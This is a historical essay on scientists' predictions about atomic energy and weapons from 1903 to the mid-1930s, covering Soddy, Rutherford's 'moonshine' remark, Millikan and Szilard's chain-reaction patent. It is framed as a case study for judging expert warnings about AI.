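# What scientists knew and predicted about atomic weapons, 1932 to 1939, and what the record implies for warnings about AI

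## What was known about the energy in atoms before 1932

Nuclear weapons draw their energy from changes in the nuclei of atoms. The United States exploded the first one in July 1945. Atomic bombs existed only in fiction in 1932, when James Chadwick discovered the neutron at Cambridge, but by the end of 1939 physicists had worked out much of the science behind them and had begun writing to governments about a possible bomb.

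Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence often go back to the years 1932 to 1939 because they are a rare case in which experts disagreed about a dangerous technology before anyone had built it. Some warned early, while others told the public not to worry. How much credit either group deserves depends on what its members could have known when they spoke. By 1932, when the neutron was discovered, scientists had already known for almost thirty years that atoms hold enormous energy, and they had argued for just as long about whether anyone would ever get it out.

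### Atoms that change by themselves

An atom has a small, heavy, positively charged core, the nucleus, with light, negatively charged electrons around it. The New Zealand physicist Ernest Rutherford reached this picture in 1911, from experiments in which Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles (fast helium nuclei that some radioactive substances give off) at thin metal foils. Nearly all went through, but a thin platinum foil deflected about one in 8,000 by more than a right angle (Kragh 2012, *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*). Rutherford concluded that only a single encounter with a very concentrated charge could do that. The nucleus is about a trillionth of a centimetre across. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* compares the nucleus in an atom to a marble in a football stadium.

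The charge on the nucleus determines which element an atom belongs to, from 1 for hydrogen to 92 for uranium. Atoms of the same element can differ in mass because their nuclei contain different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. Before the neutron was discovered in 1932, physicists assumed that nuclei were made of protons and electrons. In *The Natural and Artificial Disintegration of the Elements*, Rutherford (1924) gave the radium nucleus 226 protons and 138 electrons. This model was wrong, although it gave the right mass and charge. Rutherford also described the nucleus as "a world of its own", hardly affected by ordinary physical and chemical forces. Fire and chemical reagents rearrange an atom's outer electrons but don't change its nucleus.

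Some nuclei do change without help. Henri Becquerel found in 1896 that uranium gives off radiation, and in 1902 and 1903 Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy, working together in Montreal, explained why. The atoms of a radioactive element turn into atoms of another element, a change known as transmutation, and throw out particles as they do so. In any short interval dt a fixed fraction λdt of the remaining atoms breaks up. If N₀ atoms are present at the start, the number left after a time t is

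N(t) = N₀e^(−λt),

and half of them have gone after a time of 0.693/λ. The constant λ depends only on the kind of atom. An old radium atom is no likelier to break up in the next minute than a new one, and nothing that experimenters tried would alter the rate. Radium atoms last about 2,500 years on average, by the estimate that Soddy used in 1915, and uranium and thorium atoms last thousands of millions. The energy came out at nature's pace or it did not come out.

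### How large the store was

Radium released its energy slowly, but the release still astonished people. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a sample of radium keeps itself slightly warmer than its surroundings. Rutherford and Soddy estimated in the same year that one gram gives off at least 15,000 calories a year, and it would go on doing so for centuries. Newspapers multiplied such figures into large totals. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of forty years of talk about atomic energy, cites a claim that the energy in one gram could lift five hundred tons a mile.

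Physicists measure the energy released by individual atoms in electronvolts. One electronvolt is the energy a single unit of charge gains when it falls through one volt. Chemical reactions, including the burning of coal and the explosion of dynamite, release at most a few electronvolts per event, while a radioactive decay releases several million (MeV). Rutherford estimated in 1924 that the fastest alpha particles carry the energy of a fall through about 4 million volts, which is roughly 8 MeV because an alpha particle has two units of charge. Radioactive decay therefore releases about a million times as much energy per atom as a chemical reaction, a figure that appears in almost every popular lecture of the period.

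Rutherford and Soddy wrote in 1903 that there was no reason to think only radioactive elements held this store of energy. Rutherford explained in his 1904 textbook that, apart from their high atomic weights, the radioactive elements have no special chemical character. Science News notes that the two men drew their 1903 conclusion from experiments, two years before Albert Einstein worked out the relation between mass and energy.

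Einstein's equation, E = mc², let physicists calculate the energy released in a nuclear change by comparing weights. If the products weigh less than the ingredients, the missing mass has become energy, and because c² (the speed of light squared) is so large, a tiny loss of mass yields a great deal of energy. Francis Aston, a Cambridge experimenter, measured the weights with his mass spectrograph, which sorted atoms by mass. In 1920 the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington used Aston's figures to propose that stars get their heat by turning hydrogen into helium. Four hydrogen atoms at 1.008 each weigh 4.032, while one helium atom weighs 4, so a little under one per cent of the mass disappears when they combine. In modern figures, that is about 27 MeV for each helium atom. Aston told the British Association in 1922 that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy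 to drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back at full speed.

As Aston weighed more elements, his results formed a smooth curve. Medium-weight nuclei are the most tightly bound, so joining very light nuclei or splitting very heavy ones releases energy. Anyone with the curve could have inferred both possibilities, but Badash and colleagues found plenty of speculation about hydrogen and none about splitting a heavy nucleus into large pieces.

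### The missing link between one atom and the next

A stick of dynamite explodes because each bit of it that reacts sets off the bits beside it. By the late 1920s chemists had an exact account of how some reactions spread. Max Bodenstein had proposed in 1913 that hydrogen and chlorine combine in a chain, in which every step produces a reactive fragment that causes the next step. Nikolai Semenov in Leningrad and Cyril Hinshelwood in Oxford then studied chains that branch. If one fragment produces two, and those two produce four, the reaction accelerates. It dies out if the fragments disappear faster than they multiply, for instance by hitting the walls of the vessel. A small change in pressure can therefore determine whether a mixture ignites or does nothing.

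In lectures after the 1903 discoveries, Soddy explained that an exploding chemical passes its disturbance on, but the break-up of one radioactive atom, such as radium, does not cause another to break up. This distinction was useful because it identified what an inventor of an atomic explosive would have to supply, which was a way for each break-up to cause more.

In 1919 Rutherford published experiments in which alpha particles broke up nitrogen nuclei. In the following years he and Chadwick did the same with most of the other light elements. People could now bring about a transmutation, but only by firing vast numbers of particles for an occasional hit. Aston called the quantity of matter involved "almost inconceivably small". Each hit also needed a new alpha particle from outside, so the reaction could not spread from one nucleus to another.

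### From jokes to warnings

As early as 1903, Soddy described the earth as a storehouse of explosives, "possibly only awaiting a suitable detonator" to return it to chaos. That same year, Rutherford joked to a colleague that, with a proper detonator, an explosive wave of atomic disintegration might run through all matter and turn the whole globe into helium or something like it. The colleague published the remark as a "nightmare dream", and people later quoted Rutherford as saying that "some fool in a laboratory might blow up the universe unawares."

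The chemist William Ramsay was more careful in his presidential address to the British Association in 1911. He said that radium would make an undreamt-of explosive if it released its energy as fast as gun-cotton does, but that there was very little radium. He thought the future of the human race would change only if someone found a "catalyser" to speed up the decay of the common elements, supposing they decayed at all. In *Transmutation, a Vital Problem of the Future*, Soddy (1912) also acknowledged that the only known transmutation was the natural decay of heavy elements into lighter ones.

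Soddy had been an optimist about what would follow. In public lectures of 1908 he imagined a humanity that could thaw the poles and make deserts bloom, while conceding that nobody had a hint of how to begin. H. G. Wells read the published lectures on holiday in 1913 and turned them into a novel, *The World Set Free* (1914), which he dedicated to Soddy's book. In the novel a scientist learns to control atomic energy in 1933. A world war follows in the 1950s, and aeroplanes drop "atomic bombs" containing an artificial element called carolinum, which goes on exploding for years and leaves more than two hundred cities in ruins. Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914) traced the bomb to Soddy and summed up the physics fairly: radioactive substances give off energy as they decay, so the results would be tremendous if the decay went at explosive speed.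 That is Ramsay's "if" again, with an invented element where the catalyser should be. Rutherford told the US National Academy of Sciences in April 1914 that the idea did "not at present seem at all promising", since every attempt to alter the rate of decay had failed. (The physicist Leo Szilard, who read the novel in 1932, took more from it.)

Soddy gave the fullest warning during the First World War, in a talk to the Independent Labour Party in Aberdeen on 17 November 1915, reprinted in his *Science and Life*. He said that the energy existed but that people did "not yet" know how to use it. He told the audience that a pound of radioactive material could do the work of 150 tons of dynamite if it released its energy all at once, and asked them to imagine the current war being fought with such an explosive. He said the discovery might take years or centuries. He thought it unlikely but not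 impossible that it would come almost at once, and "pretty certain" that it would come eventually. He hoped it would not come until people understood what it involved.

The difference from 1908 was the war. In *From Alchemy to Atomic War*, Sclove (1989) argues that Soddy's foresight owed as much to politics, to Wells and to the sight of chemistry being used for explosives as it did to physics. The dates support this, since the discoveries of those years, including the nucleus and isotopes, offered no obvious clue to releasing the energy. Soddy set one technical condition, that the problem would be solved only once chemists could turn one element into another "at will". Four years later Rutherford announced a transmutation, but it produced no usable energy. A rare lucky hit may not count as "at will", but either way, Soddy's condition left out the chain that he had noticed was missing a decade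 earlier.

After the First World War, warnings became more common and the energy estimates larger. The engineer Charles Parsons told the British Association in 1919 that radium held 2.5 million times the energy of an equal weight of TNT. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that humanity would inevitably gain control of atomic energy, in the near future or perhaps after a century, and that scientists must hold themselves responsible for the consequences of their discoveries. In 1924 the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, who was defending chemical weapons and wanted to compare them with something worse, thought that only divine intervention could save people who had learned to use the forces inside the atom. He expected travel to the moon to come first, but the first moon landing was in 1969, twenty-four years after the first atomic bombs.

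None of these people had grounds for predicting a date. Wells at least admitted this in the preface to a later edition, where he said he had been "rather a slow prophet", partly to avoid shocking sceptical readers and partly to give the chemist in the story time to get on with the discovery.

### Burning oceans, and Millikan's reassurance

In a 1922 address, Aston raised the possibility that if hydrogen could turn into helium, the process might get out of control and detonate all the water on earth at once, scattering the planet into space as a new star. He called the chance too remote to consider seriously and gave no calculation. He said more about a newspaper article whose writer wanted this kind of research suppressed, and he compared the writer to the apelike ancestors who must have grumbled at the invention of cooking. Five years later, the bishop of Ripon jokingly suggested in a sermon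 that physicists and chemists take a ten-year holiday.

Rutherford had already given a reasonable argument against the fear that an atomic reaction could burn up the planet. He wrote to the chemist Arthur Smithells that if such a thing were feasible, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet", and the possibility did not worry him. After the atomic bomb had exploded, Lawrence Bragg used the same reasoning in *Science and Mankind*, which the British Crystallographic Association reproduces. He argued that if the world were explosive in this way, some accident would have set it off without our help. This reasoning works well against a catastrophe that ordinary nature could trigger, but it doesn't apply to a bomb, which needs purified materials in an arrangement that nature rarely or never produces.

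Robert Millikan, who led the California Institute of Technology and had won a Nobel Prize for measuring the charge of the electron, offered a far more detailed reassurance. In *Available Energy*, an address to industrial chemists, Millikan (1928) considered the two ways of releasing atomic energy and argued that it was neither a hope nor a danger.

He used Einstein's equation and Aston's curve to work out whether breaking up atoms could release energy. An element with an atomic weight below about 100 cannot release energy by ejecting an alpha particle, because the products would weigh more than the original atom. Such light elements make up more than 99 per cent of all matter, and disintegrating them takes energy. Only the heavy radioactive elements could release energy, and they are so scarce that they might "keep the corner peanut and popcorn man going" in a few towns. He therefore called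 the scientist who blows up the globe by tinkering "a foolish bugaboo", and said that nature had some built-in "fool-proof features".

Building atoms up was harder to dismiss as a source of energy, as Millikan acknowledged. Badash and colleagues fault him for ignoring fusion, which is not quite fair, because he wrote that turning the hydrogen of the oceans into heavier elements would yield practically unlimited energy if it could happen on earth. He ruled it out using his own measurements of cosmic rays, the penetrating radiation that arrives from space. He and G. H. Cameron had sorted these rays into three bands, with measured absorptions per metre of water of 0.35, 0.08 and 0.04. These were close to the values of 0.30, 0.08 and 0.04 predicted for rays given off when helium, oxygen and silicon form out of hydrogen, so Millikan concluded that cosmic rays were the "birth-cries" of new atoms.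 Because the rays were just as strong at midnight as at noon, he reasoned that the sun could not be making them. He inferred that atoms form only in the extreme cold and emptiness between the stars, conditions nobody could reproduce on earth.

Millikan was right about the common elements. Rock and iron have no energy to release by breaking apart, which rules out both Soddy's storehouse and Rutherford's explosive wave. But he also assumed that the scarcity of the heavy elements made them safe. As Badash and colleagues remark, even one per cent of the earth's minable crust is a very large amount of material, and the amount a weapon needs doesn't depend on how common the material is. Millikan had also considered only one way for a heavy nucleus to break up, the ejection of an alpha particle. The curve he was using doesn't limit the size of the pieces, so it also covers fission, which he didn't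 consider and which chemists identified ten years later.

The cosmic-ray argument was weaker still. The match of three numbers turned out to be a coincidence, and the rays are mostly charged particles. Time later reported that Millikan had admitted to a gathering of physicists in London that the rays seemed to come from the destruction of matter as well as its creation. Stars do make helium out of hydrogen, in the hot, dense interiors where he said it could not happen. His midnight test failed for a reason he gave in his own address, when he discussed a different process inside stars, the complete annihilation of matter. He explained that its rays would never get out, because the star's bulk would absorb them and turn them into heat. The same bulk would hide the making of helium. Few people challenged him openly, which the Science History Institute attributes to his status and expertise.

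The best-documented forecast of the 1920s was wrong on the most important point, while Soddy's, which had hardly any mechanism behind it, was right. This doesn't show that hunches are more reliable than data. Rutherford's joke, Aston's oceans and the earth reverting to chaos were also hunches, and a listener in 1928 had no good way to tell which to take seriously.

### Six stages, and the position in 1931

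People had to make several separate discoveries to get from knowing that the energy exists to knowing that a bomb is feasible. The six stages below, which nobody used at the time, help compare what people knew at different dates.

| Stage | What scientists have | Position at the end of 1931 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knowledge that the energy exists | Reached in 1903 for radium; Aston's weights extended it to other elements in the 1920s |
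| 2 | A reaction that releases it at a net loss | Barely reached: alpha particles could transform light nuclei, through very rare hits |
| 3 | A self-sustaining process conceived on paper | Not reached: chemists understood chains of molecules, and no one had described a nuclear one |
| 4 | A real substance that undergoes a suitable reaction | Not reached, outside Wells's novel |
| 5 | Measurements suggesting that the reaction can multiply | Not reached |
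| 6 | Estimates of size, cost and time | Not reached; the figures in circulation gave the energy in a pound of matter, and nothing about a device |

Natural radioactivity does not count towards the second stage, since nobody could start it or hurry it along.

A warning can come true even if it gave no one a reason to believe it, so this report calls a warning credible only if it names a specific harm, states a mechanism that other experts can check, and reaches someone able to act. Soddy's 1915 address named a specific harm but gave no mechanism. He delivered it to a meeting of a small political party in Aberdeen, and the British government took no notice. Rutherford reached someone with influence around 1930, when he told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, at a Royal Society social event that experiments on nuclear transformations might one day matter to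 the country's defence. He could not say how, and Badash and colleagues find it hard to judge whether he had an intuition or was making conversation.

In December 1931 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told readers of the *Strand* magazine that atomic energy certainly existed, and that scientists lacked a detonator but were looking for one. The word had been used in this sense since 1903, but no physicist could yet describe what the detonator would be. Graham Farmelo, who has lectured on Churchill's article, identifies it with the neutron, which Chadwick discovered a few weeks later.

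## The neutron, the splitting of lithium and Rutherford's "moonshine", 1932 to 1936

In early 1932, James Chadwick discovered the neutron at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, which Rutherford directed. Nuclei do not repel neutrons, so physicists had a new projectile to fire at them. Eight weeks later, at the same laboratory, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium with protons from a machine that gave physicists a better way of firing charged particles. Newspapers promised limitless power from the lithium experiment, and in September 1933 Rutherford called such hopes "moonshine". Writers on AI risk still quote the remark as an expert's famous mistake, but newspapers reported it differently, and whether it was a mistake depends partly on which report one reads.

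### A particle without charge

Walther Bothe and others in Germany had found that beryllium gives off a very penetrating radiation when alpha particles strike it. In Paris, Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie let this radiation fall on material containing hydrogen, and protons flew out at up to a tenth of the speed of light. They took the radiation for a kind of light and calculated that each quantum, or packet of energy, would need about 50 MeV to knock out a proton at that speed.

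Chadwick (1932), in *Possible Existence of a Neutron*, tested this idea by letting the radiation hit other elements. A quantum with enough energy to eject the protons should give a nitrogen nucleus no more than 0.4 MeV. The nucleus should travel about 1.3 millimetres through air and produce about 10,000 ions (electrically charged atoms or molecules). Chadwick counted at least 30,000 ions from some nitrogen nuclei, and he and Norman Feather saw tracks as long as 3 millimetres. The available energy was also too low to eject the protons, because a beryllium nucleus that captures an alpha particle can supply a quantum of at most 14 MeV.

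Both difficulties disappear if the radiation consists of particles with the mass of a proton and no charge. By a rough calculation, a particle of that mass, moving as fast as the ejected protons, carries about 5 MeV. In a head-on collision it gives a nitrogen nucleus about a quarter of that, roughly three times what a quantum could give. Chadwick concluded that the radiation was made of such particles after about two weeks of experiments, according to the American Physical Society. He worded this cautiously but pointed out that the rival explanation could hold only if energy and momentum were not always conserved.

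A nucleus's charge repels alpha particles and protons, and heavy nuclei repel them most strongly. A neutron has no charge, so it can enter even a heavy nucleus at low speed. Chadwick did not discuss energy in his letter, though, and physicists had no efficient way to produce neutrons. They had to fire alpha particles at beryllium, and most of the particles missed the nuclei.

### Lithium, and the promises of May 1932

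Cockcroft and Walton kept to charged particles and tried to overcome the nucleus's repulsion with speed. The theorist George Gamow had calculated that they would need less speed than people thought, because in quantum mechanics a proton without enough energy to get over the barrier around a nucleus still has a small chance of passing through it. According to CERN Courier, the two men did not quite trust his predictions and rebuilt their apparatus for 800,000 volts. Rutherford became impatient and insisted on results.

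Cockcroft and Walton split lithium on 14 April 1932 with a proton beam of 280,000 volts. From inside a lead-lined hut, they watched a zinc sulphide screen, which flashes when an alpha particle hits it. Lithium has an atomic weight of 7, and a proton brings it to 8. According to the Linda Hall Library, the resulting nucleus is unstable and breaks into two alpha particles of weight 4. In modern figures, the lithium and hydrogen atoms together weigh 8.0238 units and the two helium atoms weigh 8.0052. The missing 0.0186 units correspond to about 17 MeV of energy. They later split lithium with less than 150,000 volts.

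Reynolds's Illustrated News, a popular Sunday paper, was tipped off and questioned Rutherford before the scientific report went on sale. On 1 May it announced "Science's Greatest Discovery" across its front page. According to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*, the paper promised "limitless energy" and suggested that the electrical power available to mankind might be multiplied by 160. Rutherford had gruffly told the reporter that his conclusions were "fairly correct". Other papers were more concerned with safety. The Sunday Express assured readers that the atom was split but the world was still safe, and the Daily Mirror was content to let it be split "so long as it does not explode".

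The figure of 160 was about right for a single successful proton, since a proton accelerated through 120,000 volts carries 0.12 MeV and the 17 MeV released is about 140 times as much. But the New York Times' *Atom Torn Apart, Yielding 60% More Energy Than Used* (1932) added in its headlines that the method worked only once in 10,000,000 shots. At that rate the beam uses 1.2 million MeV to release 17 MeV, a loss of about 70,000 to one. The "60%" fits neither the single hit nor the whole beam, and perhaps came from somebody turning "160 times" into "160 per cent".

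The promises continued in the first week of January with Science News' *Economic Revolution Seen as Atom Releases Energy* (1933). Later that month, Arno Brasch of the University of Berlin told an audience that accelerating machines were unlikely to bring any benefit soon. He had more hope for his own method, which used lightning on a Swiss mountain to drive the particles. A day later, as Badash and colleagues relate, remarks by Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led to the headline "Science Now Ready to Harness Vast Force".

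### What Rutherford said at Leicester

On 11 September 1933 Rutherford opened a discussion of atomic transmutation at the British Association's meeting in Leicester. Newspapers covered these meetings closely, so he could expect anything he said about atomic power to reach a large public. Reporters agreed that he used the word "moonshine" but disagreed about what he was describing.

The broadest version of Rutherford's dismissal, with no limit of time or method, is in the scientific weekly Nature. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), signed only A. F., says that Rutherford gave "one timely word of warning" to people who looked for power in atomic transmutations: "such expectations are the merest moonshine." Today in Science History gives a similar version, in which the energy from breaking down the atom is "a very poor kind of thing" and anyone who expects power from it is talking moonshine. It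 credits these words to both The Times of London and the New York Herald Tribune.

The Times seems to have printed something narrower. In its report, reproduced in the physics blog Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), Rutherford said that a proton might release much more energy than it brought, but that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". He called the method poor and inefficient, then dismissed anyone who looked for power "in the transformation of the atoms". Most of the passage is about firing protons, and only the last phrase covers transmutation in general.

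The New York Times worded the qualification differently. In its version, which Badash and colleagues quote, anyone who says that we can use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" is talking moonshine. The subheading also referred to the present. It read "Sees 'Moonshine' in the Talk at Present of Releasing Power in Matter", according to a dealer's description of the issue, Rare Newspapers' *Ernest Rutherford... nuclear physics*. The Herald Tribune's headline the same morning was "Atom-Powered World Absurd, Scientists Told".

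Some reports abroad dropped the limits Rutherford had put on his remark. A cable to New Zealand, which ran in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) under the words "A theory exploded", reported him as saying that experiments had proved the hope of releasing nature's energy "to be moonshine". The cable's wording deserves little trust, because it also said that the atom could be split into at least 80 constituents, which looks like a garbled reference to the eighty-odd chemical elements Rutherford mentioned in the address. A month later, Canada's Calgary Daily Herald was more careful. In its version, preserved in the quotation collection *Ernest Rutherford*, he adds that the knowledge may be of practical value "some day", though there is "no indication of it yet".

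Whether Rutherford was wrong depends on which version of his words is accurate. In the New York Times's version, he correctly described the state of physics in September 1933 and made no forecast. In Nature's version, he ruled out power from transmutation altogether, and the first uranium reactor proved him wrong nine years later. The Times's version is right about protons but claims too much in its last phrase.

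Rutherford probably did qualify his statement. Three newspapers reported a qualification, each in different words, and a reporter has less reason to invent a dull qualification than to drop one. Nature's writer had to fit a long address into two pages and gave this part one sentence. Still, a listener is unlikely to have left Leicester thinking that atomic power might be ten years away.

### Six million to one

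Rutherford gave the figures behind his view in January 1936, in a lecture for the two-hundredth anniversary of James Watt's birth. Protons of one million volts split lithium far more often than protons of 20,000 volts, he said, and each split releases about 17 MeV in either case. But only about one proton in 100 million succeeds. For each success, then,

energy spent = 100,000,000 × 1 MeV = 100,000,000 MeV

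energy released = 17 MeV

and 100,000,000 ÷ 17 is about 5.9 million. The experimenter spends roughly six million units of energy for each one that comes back, before counting any waste in the machine.

This is much worse than the 70,000 to one implied by the newspaper figures of 1932. The two hit rates are inconsistent, since faster protons should succeed more often. The newspapers' one in ten million was probably too high, but the conclusion is the same with either figure.

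At one million volts, one proton in 17 would have to split a lithium nucleus for the process to release as much energy as it uses. A stronger beam does not help, because twice as many protons cause twice as many splits but also use twice as much energy. A higher voltage makes each proton more likely to cause a split, but each one that misses wastes more energy. *Advent calendar #23* compares the scheme to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

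American scientists had commented on the speech as soon as news of it reached New York. The Herald Tribune's story quoted three who accepted Rutherford's technical objections: the physicist I. I. Rabi and the chemist Victor La Mer, both at Columbia University, and the chemist Samuel Lind at the University of Minnesota. H. H. Sheldon, who chaired the physics department at New York University, would not believe that "the end of discovery of new and fundamental principles" had come. Ernest Lawrence, who was building ever larger accelerators at Berkeley, was unsure of success but called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship" and meant to keep increasing the share of particles that hit a nucleus.

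Lawrence had named the right quantity, but nobody can aim a proton at a nucleus. The proton has to pass through many electrons, which slow it down, and it usually stops before it meets a nucleus. Better machines were never likely to raise the hit rate from one in 100 million to one in 17. Sheldon's objection held up better, because a new principle did arrive. But he could not say what it would be, and he could have made the same objection to any claim that something was impossible. Rabi, La Mer and Lind had the better case in 1933, judging by what they told the newspaper.

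### Whether Rutherford was hiding something

The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford did not believe his own dismissal. *Advent calendar #23* summarises Jenkin's paper, *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine": What did Rutherford Really Mean?* On this reading, Rutherford knew that nuclear energy might be released, especially with neutrons, but he feared a new war and a new weapon, so his later negative statements were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect.

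Rutherford certainly took the possibility seriously. At a public meeting in February 1916 he said that a pound of matter contains as much energy as a hundred million pounds of coal, and he hoped that nobody would learn to release it until people had learned to live in peace. His remark to Maurice Hankey about defence points the same way, and Hankey thought that he meant it, but the evidence for it is weaker because it rests on Hankey's memory. Ronald Clark published the story in 1961 in *The Birth of the Bomb*, and later told Badash that Hankey had specifically confirmed it. By then, knowledge of Hiroshima may have made a vague remark at a party sound more like a prophecy.

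The claim of deliberate disguise is much harder to support. Rutherford had been saying discouraging things about atomic power since at least 1914. *The Power of the Atom*, a newspaper report of 1923, has him doubting that anyone could tame the atom to do our work. His reassurance to Arthur Smithells, in 1922, came in a private letter, where he had no public to mislead. He sounded much the same in 1933, so a new policy of concealment explains little. (Jenkin could answer that only the later statements were part of the policy, but then they ought to differ from the earlier ones in some way.)

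Rutherford's conduct does not fit a policy of concealment either. He let Reynolds's print its story in 1932, and in the year of the speech he and Oliphant published their own work with the new method in *Experiments on the transmutation of elements by protons* (Oliphant and Rutherford, 1933). A commenter on the blog also doubted that an ambitious scientist would suppress a great discovery out of such fears.

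Badash and colleagues have a simpler explanation, that wild speculation irritated Rutherford. In November 1936 he was still complaining in a lecture about "loose and uninformed talk of the possible dangers to the community" from science. He could have said this out of secret fear or because he was tired of reporters. The strongest evidence against Jenkin's reading is the Watt lecture, in which Rutherford explained why protons would not yield a net gain of energy and then told his audience which discovery might change that.

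### Slow neutrons

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome found that slow neutrons cause many transmutations more readily than fast ones. Rutherford said in the Watt lecture that the neutron's "extraordinary effectiveness" at very low speeds "opens up new possibilities", if someone could find a way to produce slow neutrons in quantity using little energy. He added that natural radioactive substances were then the only known source of a net gain of energy, and they gave far too little to be useful.

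Slow neutrons change the energy calculation. Accelerating a proton through one million volts takes 1 MeV, and that energy is almost always wasted because the proton misses the nucleus. A slow neutron has almost no energy, needs no push to enter a nucleus, and can keep moving through a block of material until a nucleus absorbs it, so misses no longer matter. But making the neutron still took a prohibitive amount of energy in 1936, because physicists made neutrons by firing charged particles at a target, and nearly all of those missed. Rutherford said openly that the difficulty had moved from hitting the nucleus to supplying the neutrons.

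Rutherford told his audience less about this than about the old difficulty. According to Badash and colleagues, he made essentially the same case again in *The Newer Alchemy* (1937), this time for lithium and deuterons, the nuclei of heavy hydrogen. Campbell's *Quotes By and About Rutherford* records that the book grew out of a lecture he gave at Newnham College, Cambridge, on 28 November 1936. In it he remarked that modern methods could at last make gold from platinum, a more expensive metal, in exceedingly minute quantities.

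Rutherford's 1933 dismissal of atomic power was sound for every method that anyone had tried. But the neutron had been discovered nineteen months before he spoke, and Nature's report of his speech calls the neutron "a very powerful weapon of research" a few sentences before the "moonshine" remark. Rutherford was treating it as a tool for studying nuclei, and his case against atomic power dealt with protons. Millikan had made a similar mistake in 1928, when he treated the methods he knew of as the only ones.

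Rutherford also assumed in his calculations that the experimenter had to supply every projectile. This was true of protons from a machine and of every neutron source in 1936. But if a nucleus that absorbed one neutron released two, the reaction would supply its own neutrons. Rutherford died in October 1937, before anyone had found a nucleus that did this in a way that could sustain a reaction. He had heard the idea, though, from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had been annoyed by newspaper reports of the Leicester speech.

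## Szilard's chain-reaction idea and patent, 1933 to 1938

Leo Szilard was thirty-five and out of work when he read about the Leicester speech. He had earned a doctorate in Berlin with a thesis on thermodynamics, designed a pump for liquid metals with Albert Einstein, and taught at the university. He left Germany in the spring of 1933, soon after Hitler came to power. In London he helped set up the Academic Assistance Council, which found posts for dismissed scholars, and by his own account practically everyone who came to England got a position except him. He was thinking of becoming a biologist when he thought of a chain reaction in which neutrons would produce more neutrons. He began to patent the idea in 1934, more than four years before anyone knew of a substance in which it would work.

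*Invention and Discovery*, a page on the website Leo Szilard Online, calls Szilard "the legally recognized inventor of the atomic bomb". The historian Alex Wellerstein went through the patent line by line on his blog, Restricted Data, and concluded that it doesn't describe a bomb, and doesn't really describe a reactor either. Szilard's letters from the 1930s help decide between these views, and they don't always agree with what he and his friends remembered later.

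### A street corner in London

Szilard tape-recorded his account of the idea around 1960. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that reports of Rutherford's speech set him thinking as he walked around London. He stopped for a red light at Southampton Row, and as it changed, he realized that if some element emitted two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. He didn't know which element that might be or how to look for it.

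With such an element, the experimenter would have to supply only the first neutron, and Rutherford's calculation for protons would no longer apply. The first neutron produces two, those two produce four, and if none are lost there are over a thousand after ten rounds and over a million after twenty. The mass has to be large because in a small lump most neutrons would escape through the surface before hitting a nucleus.

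Nobody wrote any of this down at the time, so the date is uncertain. Richard Rhodes opened *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) with the scene at the traffic light and set it on 12 September 1933, the morning after the speech. A US Department of Energy history, OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, also has September. The guide to his archive, Online Archive of California's *Leo Szilard Papers*, has October, and the Atomic Archive quotes Szilard himself as recollecting October. When he recorded the story he could not say whether the British Association had met in August, September or October, and his editors settled on September. (The date on Leo Szilard Online, 12 September 1932, is a year before the speech and must be a mistake.)

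The exact month matters less than whether the idea was as clear in 1933 as Szilard made it sound in 1960. The earliest documents date from March 1934. On 12 March he applied for his first patent in the field. On 17 March he sent a copy of Wells's *The World Set Free* to Sir Hugo Hirst, the head of the General Electric Company, a large British manufacturer (1934). He recommended three paragraphs about a new source of energy and called the rest of the book rather boring. "Of course, all this is moonshine," he wrote, but he added that the physicists who had conclusive arguments against atomic power might be missing the point. He evidently had Rutherford in mind, so the letter supports his later account of what set him thinking, though it doesn't mention neutrons or chain reactions.

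There are also reasons to doubt that the whole idea came to Szilard at once. Chemistry World's *Triggering a nuclear chain reaction* traces the concept to an exchange of ideas between disciplines. Chemists already knew about branching chain reactions, and Szilard's friend Michael Polanyi had run a division of an institute for physical chemistry in Berlin. Szilard also dated his interest in nuclear physics to 1932 in *Biographical Data and List of Publications of Leo Szilard*, saying that he discussed possible experiments that year with the Berlin physicist Lise Meitner.

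### Whom he told, and what Rutherford heard

Szilard discussed the idea with two physics professors in London, G. P. Thomson and Patrick Blackett, but neither was enthusiastic. Blackett told him that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England, though a Russian government might pay for them. Szilard then approached a chemist, the Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann, because chemists already used the term "chain reaction". He asked Weizmann for £2,000 to build some apparatus and hire somebody to test all ninety-two elements one by one. Weizmann consulted Polanyi, who thought that the experiment ought to be done, but the money never came. After Hiroshima, Weizmann told Szilard that he had tried to raise it and failed.

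The physicist Edward Teller, a fellow Hungarian and friend of Szilard's, said in an account quoted by Mainstream Weekly that Szilard went to see Rutherford in the mid-1930s and got through a few sentences before Rutherford "threw him out of his office". In an interview for Web of Stories, Teller said that Rutherford's rejection annoyed Szilard so much that he took out a patent. But Teller never met Rutherford, and he admitted in the same interview that he could not put his memories of the period in order.

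Szilard's letters from 1936 give a less dramatic account. On 21 May he reminded Rutherford that "some two years ago" he had mentioned some patents, for which he had applied in March 1934. The same day he told John Cockcroft in a letter that he had made "only a passing remark" about them in a "short interview" with Rutherford. The letters place the meeting in the spring or summer of 1934, after the first application, so a rebuff from Rutherford cannot have prompted Szilard to file it. Szilard might have played down a quarrel out of tact, because he wanted Rutherford's help. Still, he wrote the letters two years after the meeting, while Teller's stories came decades after it and at second hand.

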